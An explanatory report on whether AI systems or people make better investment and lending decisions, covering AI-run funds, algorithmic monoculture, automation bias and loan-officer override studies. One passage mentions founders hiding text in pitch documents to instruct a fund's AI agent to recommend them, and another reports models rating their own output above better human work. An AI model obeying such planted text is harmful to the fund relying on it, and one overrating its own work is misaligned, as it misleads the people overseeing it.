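Caner and colleagues tried up to 18 ways of weighting the stocks and reported the best one after seeing the results, which can make a strategy look good by chance. Over 31 months, the best of 18 unrelated strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of zero would show a ratio of about 1.1 on average. The methods here were closely related, so the exaggeration should be smaller. In the longer test, the agents did better without ratings under 17 of the 18 methods, so the harm from adding ratings doesn't depend on the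 choice of method. The evidence that the agents beat the formula alone is much weaker. Their best result was only slightly higher than the formula's, and they were ahead under nine of the 15 methods that allow a comparison.

The researchers attribute the poor results with ratings to analysts' emotions and overreactions, especially when the market fell in 2022. But the design of the test may also have contributed. Analysts could not see or veto the agents' choices. When the two agents agreed on a stock, it stayed in the portfolio whatever the analysts thought, so the ratings could only add stocks. The formula for the final weights also did not distinguish buy signals from sell signals. The experiment therefore shows that mechanically adding ratings made this system worse, but it did not test having a person review the system's decisions.

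The ratings did help in the shorter period, when selecting stocks by ratings alone did better than both the index and the formula without any selection. Caner and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that the advantages of language models disappeared over longer periods and larger groups of stocks. Even 31 months may be too short to tell whether a system's results reflect more than luck.

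### Funds that choose their own stocks

Live funds avoid contamination because future market outcomes cannot be in the model's training data. By October 2026, fewer than six exchange-traded funds relied entirely on AI for research and stock selection, according to CNA's *AI-powered stock funds bet bots can pick stocks faster and better*. Together they managed about $30 million, in an industry of nearly $17 trillion.

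When Ai Funds (2026) launched the listed fund HIAI, it explained that the fund's model, BAILA, picks 40 to 60 stocks from the 1,000 most heavily traded in America, sets how much of each to hold, and reviews them weekly. The model can also move money into cash when it estimates that risk has risen. People still run the company that built the model, and another investment firm, Milliman, serves as the fund's sub-adviser.

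All five funds that CNA lists were ahead of the S&P 500 in mid-October.

| Fund | Started in 2026 | Gain | S&P 500 over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIAI | 21 August | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| FINQ, ordinary share fund | 5 February | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| FINQ, dollar-neutral fund | 5 February | 25.4% | 11.0% |
| Pacer, S&P 500 fund | Early May | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Pacer, world fund | Early May | 10.3% | 5.8% |

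HIAI's lead of 1.6 percentage points could easily be luck. If its margin over the index has a standard deviation of ten points a year, like the stock picker's in the earlier example, it is about 3.8 points over 54 days. The evidence is stronger for FINQ's ordinary fund, whose lead of 13 points over eight months is about 1.6 standard deviations on the same assumption. That is encouraging but still below the usual threshold of two.

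The index is a poor comparison for FINQ's other fund. CNA describes the fund as currency-hedged, but FINQ (2026) calls it dollar-neutral, which normally means it bets equal amounts on some shares rising and others falling. Such a fund should gain little from a rising market, so its 25% return suggests that its individual bets did very well, that it took a lot of risk, or both.

BAILA's record running other portfolios since 2019 is only a partial guide to HIAI. Earlier versions' recommendations were limited to being fully in the market or fully out, while the version Ai Funds (2026) released in February can set any position in between. HIAI also charges 0.87% a year, according to Pensions & Investments' *HIAI* (2026), so its stock picks have to beat the index by about that much for investors to do better than they would in a very cheap index fund.

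Earlier AI funds mostly did badly. A 2023 Wall Street Journal analysis, republished by Mint as *AI Funds Are Missing Out on the AI Stock Boom*, found that almost all of 13 such funds were behind their benchmarks. One did not buy shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, because its model rated them as too expensive after a sharp rise. The shares rose more than 135% in a little over half a year. The Daily Upside's *AI-Powered ETFs Aren’t Living Up to Investor Expectations* reports that of 12 AI-powered funds that the research firm Morningstar began tracking around 2020, seven later closed.

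Those funds used older technology, so their failures don't show that current models will fail too. But the failures give investors a reason to follow every fund from its launch. If the weaker funds of 2026 also close, a list of the survivors in 2031 will make AI managers look better than they were.

Many investors still seem to want a person involved. In February, Pictet, a Swiss asset manager, launched a fund that uses AI under human supervision. By October it had gained 14.8%, less than either FINQ fund, but had attracted $163 million, about five times as much as all the fully automated funds together. Dan Taylor, a senior investment executive at Man Group, told CNA that he worries about how AI will handle extreme and unlikely events. None of the five automated funds has been through a long market decline, so HIAI's ability to move into cash in time is untested.

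## What can slow human judgment add when a machine can cover far more?

The case for keeping a human manager rests largely on what a careful person might notice, but careful people examine very few opportunities. Americans start hundreds of thousands of companies a year, and the average venture firm considers 200 and backs four, according to figures that Lyonnet and Stern cite. A firm that never looks at a good company loses as much as one that rejects it.

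In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, software found twice as many successes as partners with perfect judgment could have found among the 100 they had time to study. Covering more companies matters less to a fund that can back only four, because it doesn't need a long list of good ones. Even so, it can usually choose better from a larger pool.

Human attention also follows personal networks. Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues (2021) found in *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing* that a founder and an investor had attended the same university in a third of venture deals. Investors may know more about fellow graduates, so this doesn't prove that they choose badly. *Networking Frictions in Venture Capital, and the Gender Gap in Entrepreneurship* (Howell and Nanda, 2024) provides a cleaner test. It studies a Harvard Business School startup competition in which chance determined how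 many venture investors sat on each judging panel. Men who faced more investors were substantially more likely to start a venture-backed company after graduating. Their ideas should have been no better on average, so meeting investors probably made the difference.

### Facts that nobody has recorded

A person can notice that a file is incomplete and find what is missing. The Chinese loan officers in Liu's study did this when they phoned a shop owner about a jump in cash flow, and what they learned helped predict repayment. An AI agent can also search for documents and send questions, so people's remaining advantage is mainly access, since a customer may say something in person that she would not put in an email.

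Whether an investigation is worth doing depends on how much money is at stake. Suppose one investigation in 20 turns up a fact that saves half the money. Each investigation is then worth an average of $50,000 on a $2 million investment, but only $178 on a $7,100 loan, which is about the average size on Upstart's platform. That $178 would pay for a few hours of a loan officer's time at most.

People may also treat a personal liking as information. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, obtained the internal scores of a large American accelerator for 2017 to 2019. A venture firm runs the accelerator, and its staff scored each detailed application alone before meeting the founders. Judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or university scored the same startup 8% to 11% higher than other judges did.

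This effect was concentrated among startups with little revenue or inexperienced founders, where hard information is scarcest and an investor's personal impressions ought to be most useful. Scores from judges who resembled the founders also predicted later performance less well than other judges' scores, so the resemblance probably didn't give them useful private knowledge.

### When waiting is worth money

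A fund that can't resell its stake has a reason to delay. Suppose the dental software company hopes to win a contract with a national chain of clinics. A stake costs $1 million today. It will be worth $3 million if the company wins the contract, which has a 40% chance, and nothing if it doesn't. The expected profit from investing now is

0.4 × $3 million − $1 million = $0.2 million

If the fund can wait for the result and still buy at today's price, it will invest only after good news. Ignoring interest, its expected profit is then

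0.4 × ($3 million − $1 million) = $0.8 million

The $0.6 million difference is the *option value* of waiting, meaning the gain from keeping the choice open. A rule of backing every company with a positive expected profit would give up this gain, even if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

The gain depends on the circumstances. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the expected profit in millions of dollars.

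| Situation | Invest now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The fund can't resell, and the price stays at $1 million | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The fund can resell for $0.9 million after bad news | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| A rival has a 50% chance of taking the deal first | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The price rises to $2.5 million after good news | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Waiting is most useful when the fund can't undo the investment and rivals won't raise the price in the meantime. In listed markets neither condition usually holds, since a fund can sell shares in a large company quickly and public news soon changes their price.

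But a fund can wait without relying on a person. It can program software to compare investing now with investing later, or it can buy a small stake today with a right to buy more after the result. Waiting also helps only if new information arrives. A committee that rereads the same file a month later bears the cost of the delay without learning anything new.

### When every fund uses the same judge

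*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The paper proves that both firms can end up with worse hires on average after adopting an algorithm more accurate than their staff, even though adopting it was each firm's best choice.

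A simplified investment version shows how this can happen. Two funds look at the same list of companies. One company will earn $10 million for whichever fund backs it, and the rest will break even. Each fund's staff spot that company half the time, independently of the other fund's staff. The software spots it 70% of the time but gives both funds the same answer. If both funds spot the company, whichever chooses first gets it. A fund that misses it backs another one.

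| Method | Expected profit | Total | Chance that nobody backs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use staff | $3.75 million each | $7.5 million | 25% |
| Both use software | $3.5 million each | $7 million | 30% |
| One uses each | $5.25 million with software, $3.25 million with staff | $8.5 million | 15% |

A fund earns more with software whatever its rival does. Switching from staff to software raises its expected profit from $3.75 million to $5.25 million if the rival uses staff, and from $3.25 million to $3.5 million if the rival uses software. So both funds switch, and each earns $0.25 million less than when both relied on staff. Their combined profit is highest when one uses staff and the other uses software, because staff and software make different mistakes.

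The loss is fairly small in this example. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much value selfish choices can destroy in a related hiring model, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. The effect on individual applicants could be more serious. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, about 3 good applicants in 10,000 are refused by all five. If the lenders share one model, that number rises to 2,000. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this kind of result outcome homogenization.

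Human judges aren't automatically independent either. Partners who attended the same universities hear about the same deals, and two partners who ask the same language model for a first opinion may repeat its mistakes.

Using models from different developers may help less than hoped. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 16 questions from psychology experiments to 12 models, three each from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. In one experiment, a participant receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In a second version, she receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are identical, but most people take the certain $500 in the first version and gamble in the second.

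The more advanced models were good at questions about probability and evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. On the six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, the more advanced models tended to be less rational by the standard theory. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical irrational human answer to four of them, while the older Claude 2 gave it to only one. Telling a model to act as a rational investor reduced the biases only modestly.

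All 12 models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to the ones funds use today. The trend is still a reason to test newer models for these biases, since greater ability didn't remove them. An investment strategist writing in The Jakarta Post takes the study as a sign of where human managers can still outperform. But people gain no advantage over a model when most of them make the same mistake, and a human reviewer who shares the bias may well approve it.

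### Scores that applicants can learn

Once applicants know what raises a score, some will raise theirs without improving the business. For example, a borrower can pay off a credit card the day before the lender checks and run up the debt again a week later.

Suppose a fund's software looks for companies with a lot of press coverage. Of 1,000 companies, 50 will succeed and 950 will fail. The coverage goes to 30 of the successes and 95 of the failures, so a company with coverage succeeds 24% of the time. If weak companies buy publicity until 380 of the failures have coverage, that figure drops to about 7%, close to the base rate of 5%. The software's past record will look excellent until the new companies start to fail, which could take years.

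Some responses to a score are useful, as when a borrower becomes safer by paying off her debt for good. The problem is with signs that are easy to fake, so a lender can rely more on bank records than on an applicant's own description. The DealsFlow system similarly caps high ratings that lack outside support.

People can also be manipulated. Founders rehearse their pitches, and the car lender's underwriters bent a rule themselves by keeping risky loans just below the 125% limit. But a human investor is harder to prepare for because a founder can't practise on her a thousand times. If a fund's agent runs on a publicly available language model, a founder can revise the pitch until that model rates it highly. A pitch document could also contain hidden text that instructs the agent to recommend the company.

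A fund can make these tricks riskier without having a person study every file. It can pick a few companies at random and have someone call their customers.

### Deciding what counts as success

A lender can use a well-calibrated score to learn that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, but whether to lend also depends on the lender's goals. If the lender earns 10 cents per dollar on a loan that is repaid and loses 50 cents per dollar on one that isn't, such loans lose 2 cents per dollar on average. A hedge fund would refuse them, but a credit union might accept the loss to help its members start businesses. More repayment data would make the 80% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which lender has the better goal.

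This argument supports human control over the aim, but it doesn't give a reason for a person to review each loan. People can choose the aim once and write it down, like the investment policy in the system with 44 agents.

Written policies have gaps. A committee may not realise that it objects to funding an aggressive debt collector until a very profitable one applies. If the software fills the gap, the decision will reflect an attitude to risk or fairness that nobody at the firm chose, although the firm generally remains legally responsible. A committee can probably find these gaps most easily by reviewing a sample of real decisions.

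A technical setting can also hide the choice of goal. Lyonnet and Stern's model predicted the logarithm of revenue, which favours steady businesses over long shots. A programmer might choose the logarithm because it suits the data, and the partners might never learn that it changed the kind of company they back.

### Who will still be able to review?

Someone who only checks the software's decisions gets less practice making her own. Suppose a loan officer used to make 1,000 loans a year, of which 50 defaulted. If software now handles 90% of them, and the rest default at the same rate, she sees five defaults a year. If the software sends her only the doubtful cases, she may also forget what an ordinary application looks like.

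The loss could be greater for new staff, because people learn the work partly by reading routine files. Car lenders were already short of trained underwriters when the pandemic began. After a decade of automation, a lender's remaining officers might also have lost the habit of judging cases themselves.

Lost skill matters only if it would have improved decisions, and in the car lender's experiment the software did better than the people it might replace. Officers can also practise on old applications. An officer can judge 200 of them in a week and find out at once who repaid, which is much faster than waiting for the results of new loans. But old files give her no practice in questioning a shop owner. They also reflect past conditions, and a lender may need her most when conditions have changed.

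### Does taking longer help?

Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied more than 8,000 deals at one early-stage venture firm and found that the deals the firm investigated more thoroughly did better. Investors spend more time on companies that already look promising, so this shows that they have some ability to recognise promise, but not that the extra time improved their judgment. The founding team predicted which startups would raise their initial funding, but the product and market better explained long-term success, so spending more time with charming founders could make a decision worse.

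Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed changing the order of the work instead of its length. They describe their method, the *Mediating Assessments Protocol*, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. An investment committee would use it as follows:

1. Before studying the company, the committee chooses a handful of qualities that matter, such as the founders' technical skill and how easily rivals could copy the product.
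2. People rate each quality separately, using only the evidence about that quality and without influencing one another.
3. The committee goes through the ratings one at a time. It discusses the company as a whole only when all the ratings are on display, unless it finds something like accounting fraud that settles the matter.

Kahneman said in an interview carried by NZ Herald that one of the main purposes was "basically to delay intuition". People form an overall impression quickly and then fit later facts to it. For example, an investor who has just seen an impressive product demonstration may also rate the founders too highly. The errors in her ratings are then correlated, so averaging the ratings removes less noise.

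Most of the evidence comes from job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman, then in the Israeli army, replaced interviewers' general impressions of recruits with separate scores for six traits, including punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than the general impressions had. Interviewers' intuitive ratings were also useful when they gave them after scoring the six traits, and combining these ratings with the average predicted performance best.

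There is much less evidence from investing. One venture firm that adopted the method compares each founder with a list of founders it already knows, so "strong" becomes something like "as good as our top five". Its members say the process saves time and has improved several decisions, but these are their own impressions. The article reports no returns because those would take years.

The protocol also leaves the final decision to discussion, without fixed weights for the ratings, because executives tend to reject a mechanical rule. Dawes's results suggest that adding up the ratings might do as well or better. A committee could record that total before its discussion and later check whether the total or the committee's decision had been right more often.

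At the accelerator that Fitzgerald and Ray studied, staff followed the solo scoring by interviewing the best applicants together for 30 minutes and discussing them, and then each submitted a new score. A second round with a 45-minute interview decided who got a place. Fitzgerald and Ray compared 94 startups that won places because of their final scores with 88 rejected startups that would have won places on their solo scores. The 94 were more likely to survive and raised more money.

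But the accelerator had also invested in those 94 and put them through a 12-week training programme, which could account for some or all of the difference. The interviews also gave judges new information, so Fitzgerald and Ray can't isolate the effect of discussion. The change in the scores is easier to interpret. After judges had questioned founders together and talked, they no longer showed a significant preference for founders who resembled them.

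The accelerator's judges wrote down independent scores before they discussed the startups, which fits Sibony's advice that people should judge separately before anyone combines their views. They were also willing to change their minds, since their scores after the first interview typically differed by 15% to 25% from their earlier ones.

### When one enthusiast is enough

Many venture firms don't require their partners to agree on a deal. For *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) surveyed 55 of the largest American venture firms, and 35 responded. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% let a single partner approve a deal whatever the others thought, and another 30% allowed it unless a colleague used a veto. When the same firms invested at the next stage, only 20% let a single partner decide, and far more required a majority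 or a consensus.

*Catching outliers*, a later version of the paper by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, reports that the firms' stated reason is to catch rare, exceptional companies. In its model, each partner can judge a different quality of a company, and the results show when the firms' reasoning is sound.

Suppose a company's value is the sum of five qualities, and each of five partners can judge a different one. Nearly every quality is worth $1 million, but a rare one is worth $100 million. Almost every company worth more than $100 million will have one extraordinary quality and four ordinary ones. Four partners will see nothing special and vote no, so the company will lose a majority vote. If no quality could be worth more than $10 million, a company worth $45 million would have to be good at nearly everything, and most partners would vote for it.

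Averaging scores only partly solves the problem. On a scale from 0 to 100, a partner who thinks a company is ten times better than anything she has seen can still give it only 100.

In a numerical example with five partners and 25 investments, Malenko and colleagues calculated the chance that at least one investment would return at least ten times the money. It was 55.7% if one partner's support was enough to invest, 20.2% with a majority vote and 15% if everyone had to agree. These figures come from a model with inputs chosen to resemble venture capital, not from the results of real funds. The advantage of requiring only one supporter disappears if partners use that rule to push through pet projects.

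The accelerator's records partly support the idea. Fitzgerald and Ray treated an applicant's highest single score as a sign of a champion. They compared 48 funded startups that had won places on their average scores alone with 63 rejected startups that would have won places on their highest scores. The funded startups failed less often and raised more money, which again may reflect the accelerator's help. But there was some evidence that the rejected startups included more very large successes. They had received neither money nor training from the accelerator, so its help can't explain that result. The numbers are small enough that a few companies could have decided the result.

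A champion rule might partly help the funds that Bonelli found were backing fewer breakthroughs after adopting data tools. It would let one partner back an unusual company despite a mediocre score, but only if the company had reached a partner. The rule depends on people knowing different things, not on how long they take to decide.

### Software can take its time too

AI agents can now work on one problem for days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. OpenAI designed GPT-6.2 Astra for projects such as drafting an investment memo, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

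The length of tasks agents can complete is also growing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished the company's own research tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Software may keep the separate ratings in the Mediating Assessments Protocol more independent than people can. A partner can't forget an impressive demonstration when she rates the founders, but a fund can run a language model afresh for each quality and show it only the relevant documents, so that no rating affects the next. The separate runs may still share the model's errors, so a human rating could add something even if it were no more accurate.

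Longer work isn't necessarily better. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave results for six models, including two newer ones. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

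The kinds of mistake the models make matter more to investors than their average performance. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. An agent that keeps its first answer gains little from another day of work, and a memo that puts the decisive fact on page 30 leaves the investor to find it herself. The models also rated their own output above better human work, which suggests that a fund shouldn't rely on a model alone to compare its analysis with an analyst's.

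None of these tasks was an investment decision. The best average score also rose by 17 points within weeks, so the weaknesses may not last. Epoch's expectations of its employees, the standard used for comparison, may be higher than the quality of work an investment committee receives from a tired analyst. A fund could test how agents compare with its own analysts by removing the names from past memos, mixing in some that agents wrote, and having the partners grade them all.

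## Does giving a person the final say improve automated recommendations?

Many firms let software recommend and a person decide. This beats using the software alone only if the person corrects more mistakes than she introduces. The earlier stock-screening experiment didn't test this, because no analyst saw the software's choices. A proper test would compare people alone, software alone, and the two together on the same kind of case.

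In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments, dating from January 2020 to June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well software did alone, and how well the two did together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. In over 95% of the arrangements tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output.

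The table gives the average results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Combination compared with | Experiments included | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or software | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
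| The better of the two | Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two | Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two | People were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two | Software was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People working with software usually did better than people alone, but worse than good software alone. In one experiment, people correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time, the software 73%, and the two together 69%, so people's changes added a net four errors per 100 reviews. When the same researchers tested bird photographs, people alone got 81% right, the software 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, a lender that bought software because it was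 more accurate than its staff may lose accuracy by giving staff the final say.

Results varied very widely between the experiments behind these averages. The comparison is also harsh, since a firm may not know in advance whether its people or its software will do better. The evidence ends in mid-2023, so it is a weak guide to current language-model agents.

Later reviews have not settled the question. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) returns to the same experiments and argues that their design may explain part of the poor result, because people learn which sources to trust when they are told the right answer after each case. Loan officers and venture investors rarely get such feedback quickly, so the poor result may still apply to them. Haag (2026) pooled experiments with 4,589 participants on AI that explains its output, but compared people's decisions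 with and without AI support, so the results can't show whether people improve on the software's own recommendations.

### Two opposite mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. A more accurate model can strengthen this bias. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of loan applications, and an attentive officer catches half of the errors, which leaves 5%. The lender then buys a model that is wrong about only 6%. The officer finds so few mistakes that she stops checking, and the final error rate rises from 5% to 6%.

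In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this reasoning formally and tested it on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. Those who trusted high-quality software too much made worse choices. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the research page of information systems researcher Tian Lu, describes similar evidence from a purchasing experiment at a Chinese environmental technology company. When buyers saw the software's recommendations, they put in less effort and the company's costs went up.

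*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when doing so would improve the decision. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues list several causes from earlier research. People forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's, they distrust algorithms on subjective questions, and professionals may see them as a threat to their authority. A loan officer may also override the software to show that the lender still needs her.

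Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, but also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. A loan officer would make the second mistake if she worried about a missed payment, then worried more when she saw a high risk score that was mainly due to that payment. On average, the AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but extra contextual information did.

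Experts may also largely ignore a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested this in selective college admissions, where two models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. The study covered 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, and reviewers saw one of each applicant's two scores, chosen at random. The rate of favourable decisions was about 4% when reviewers saw the lower score and 0.4 percentage points higher when they saw the higher one. This difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points, so the higher score might have raised an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter.

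### Bankers with the same facts as the model

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with 27 bankers at two branches of a German savings bank. The bank was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans, and the bankers had to recommend which loans were worth buying. The researchers used 24 past loans whose outcomes they knew. Each banker judged ten of them, saw a model's risk ratings and then judged them again.

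The model was trained on about a million loans but used only seven facts about each, such as the borrower's income and the loan's purpose. The bankers saw the same seven facts. Their final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the model's. Because there were so few bankers, the confidence interval runs from roughly −8 to +2 points. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment can't rule out a substantial loss of accuracy.

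The bankers' final recommendations differed from the model's 30% of the time. For yes-or-no decisions, the effect of such departures on accuracy is

change in accuracy = share of cases changed × (2 × share of changes that are right − 1)

A loss of three points from changing 30% of cases means that about 45% of the changes were right. That is close to chance, as one would expect from people who had no facts that the model lacked. The bankers may have made some of the changes unintentionally, since they saw the model's risk ratings but not its recommendations.

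### Loan officers who could ask questions

The loan officers that Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* had more information to work with. They work for a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company used human experts until 2020 and only software from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought people back. A new 24% cap on interest rates had limited how much it could charge risky borrowers, and it wanted to attract a wider range of businesses, for which soft information would probably matter more.

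The software uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who makes the final decision after an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The software had recommended rejecting 61% of them. Officers approved an average of 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest, while the software recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2%.

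On average, the officers' changes increased profit by about 0.2% of the amount borrowed. That is roughly 200 yuan, or $29, on a loan of 100,000 yuan, before staff costs such as the officer's half hour. An earlier version of the paper found that officers reduced profit by about 0.5%.

The estimate changed sign because nobody observed what the software's terms would have earned. In an example from the paper, the software recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, but the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much under the software's limit, earning the company 3,491 yuan, so they calculate that the officer added 2,442 yuan. But the borrower could have drawn the full 100,000 under that limit. In that case, the company would have earned 6,982 yuan at the higher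 rate, and the officer's changes cost it 1,049 yuan.

The two versions of the paper made different assumptions about interest rates. The software generates a rate even for applicants it recommends rejecting, and the earlier version assumed that these applicants would have paid that rate. The newer version uses the average rate on loans approved in the previous month, which makes the software's terms look less profitable.

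Both versions also credit the software with a hypothetical loan to applicants it recommended rejecting. If the company had followed the software, those applicants would have received no loan, so an officer who overruled a rejection was responsible for the loan's whole profit or loss. Her true contribution, positive or negative, could be much larger than 0.2%.

The study also covers only approved loans, so it can't show what happened when officers turned down applicants whom the software had accepted. This gap is serious because the two kinds of override need different levels of accuracy. The lender described earlier, which needed five good loans out of six to break even, should overrule a rejection only if the applicant's chance of repaying is above five in six, but should overrule an approval whenever the chance of default is above one in six. Officers could have been wrong about most of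 the applicants they turned away and still have saved the company money, or they could have refused so many good ones that they wiped out the gains elsewhere.

### What helped the officers and what misled them

The study gives better evidence on when officers did relatively well. The table shows the study's estimates, converted into percentage points of the amount borrowed. Each figure compares the officers' contribution on loans that have the listed feature with their contribution on loans that don't.

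| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 |
| Officer assessed a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | 14% | +0.22 |
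| Officer approved the loan at a busy time of day | 26% | −0.23 |
| Officer approved it around a public holiday | 5% | −0.38 |
| Officer requested documents the software had already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind the usual pace of approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
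| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |

Officers did better when they recorded soft information that a file tends to leave out. For example, one noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a family home renovation that was now finished. The software had data on the debts but perhaps not on the reason for them.

Access to soft information doesn't guarantee a better decision. An officer's contribution was one percentage point lower when the borrower came from the officer's home province, even though the officer may well understand such a borrower better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to leniency towards people from home. They also attribute the losses when officers fell behind to approval targets, and the losses at busy times and around holidays to fatigue.

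The evidence of algorithm aversion is weaker because it relies on the assumption that officers should defer to the software when a borrower has several loans, since it handles complicated debts better. But officers generally lent more than the software recommended, and a larger loan loses more money if it defaults. Officers could therefore look worse on any group of borrowers with more defaults, even if they had no particular dislike of algorithms. The result shows that officers didn't cut these loans enough, but it doesn't explain why.

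In July 2024 the company began to judge officers on their loans' default rates as well as on the number of loans they approved. After that, notes about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains, and hometown ties and remote locations did less harm. But the losses that the researchers link to aversion and fatigue grew.

### Giving suppliers a slider

Chen and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened without the officers. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) used a randomised experiment instead. It studied 428 companies that supply goods on credit and have almost 500,000 customers between them. The companies subscribe to Credit2B, a service whose model predicts late payment and recommends a credit limit for each customer. Half of them received an on-screen slider that let them move the recommended limit up or down.

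The suppliers with sliders increased their departures from the model's limits by 18% more than the others did. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall. Their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores then improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers.

Suppliers with sliders managed credit risk better only when the customer was a private firm with neither public accounts nor a social media page. This fits the idea that people add most where the model has the least information. It also shows that a model can come to handle more cases, since Costello and colleagues think this one had learned to use social media, which made private firms with a page less obscure.

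Where suppliers competed for the same customer, those with sliders took on worse credit risks but gained more sales orders. The model was trained to predict late payment, but the suppliers also wanted to sell their goods. An override that looks like a mistake when judged on late payment can therefore still serve the firm's aims, though the experiment was too short to show whether the extra sales were worth the risk.

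In *Technology is changing lending* (2020), a discussion of the experiment, Andrew Sutherland argues instead that the slider mainly reminded suppliers that they could depart from the model's recommendations. Even before the experiment, their actual limits differed from the recommended ones by more than 50% on average, and suppliers without the slider could still ignore the model.

The changes were nearly three times as large for newer customers as for long-standing ones. One would expect the reverse if suppliers had been using knowledge built up over years. The changes also appeared larger for publicly held companies than for private ones. A slider may prompt a supplier to reconsider a new customer, but she hardly needs a reminder to use her judgment about an obscure firm she knows well.

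Sutherland's argument explains well where the changes were made, but less well why the benefit was limited to the firms with the least public information. A second look may have helped only when the supplier could find information that the model didn't have. Because both groups could overrule the model, the experiment shows the effect of encouraging people to use their judgment, but not what would have happened if the model had set every limit alone.

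### A few well-chosen disagreements

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Hongchang Wang, Yingjie Zhang and Tian Lu describe a field experiment in which evaluators working with an algorithm made better decisions on loan applications than either did alone. The evaluators first judged each application by themselves, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. Some received much more information about applicants than others, and some also saw the algorithm's reasons.

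Lu says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate and the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Evaluators were most likely to be right when they overrode a recommendation whose stated reasons seemed inconsistent, but disagreeing with the algorithm too much made decisions worse.

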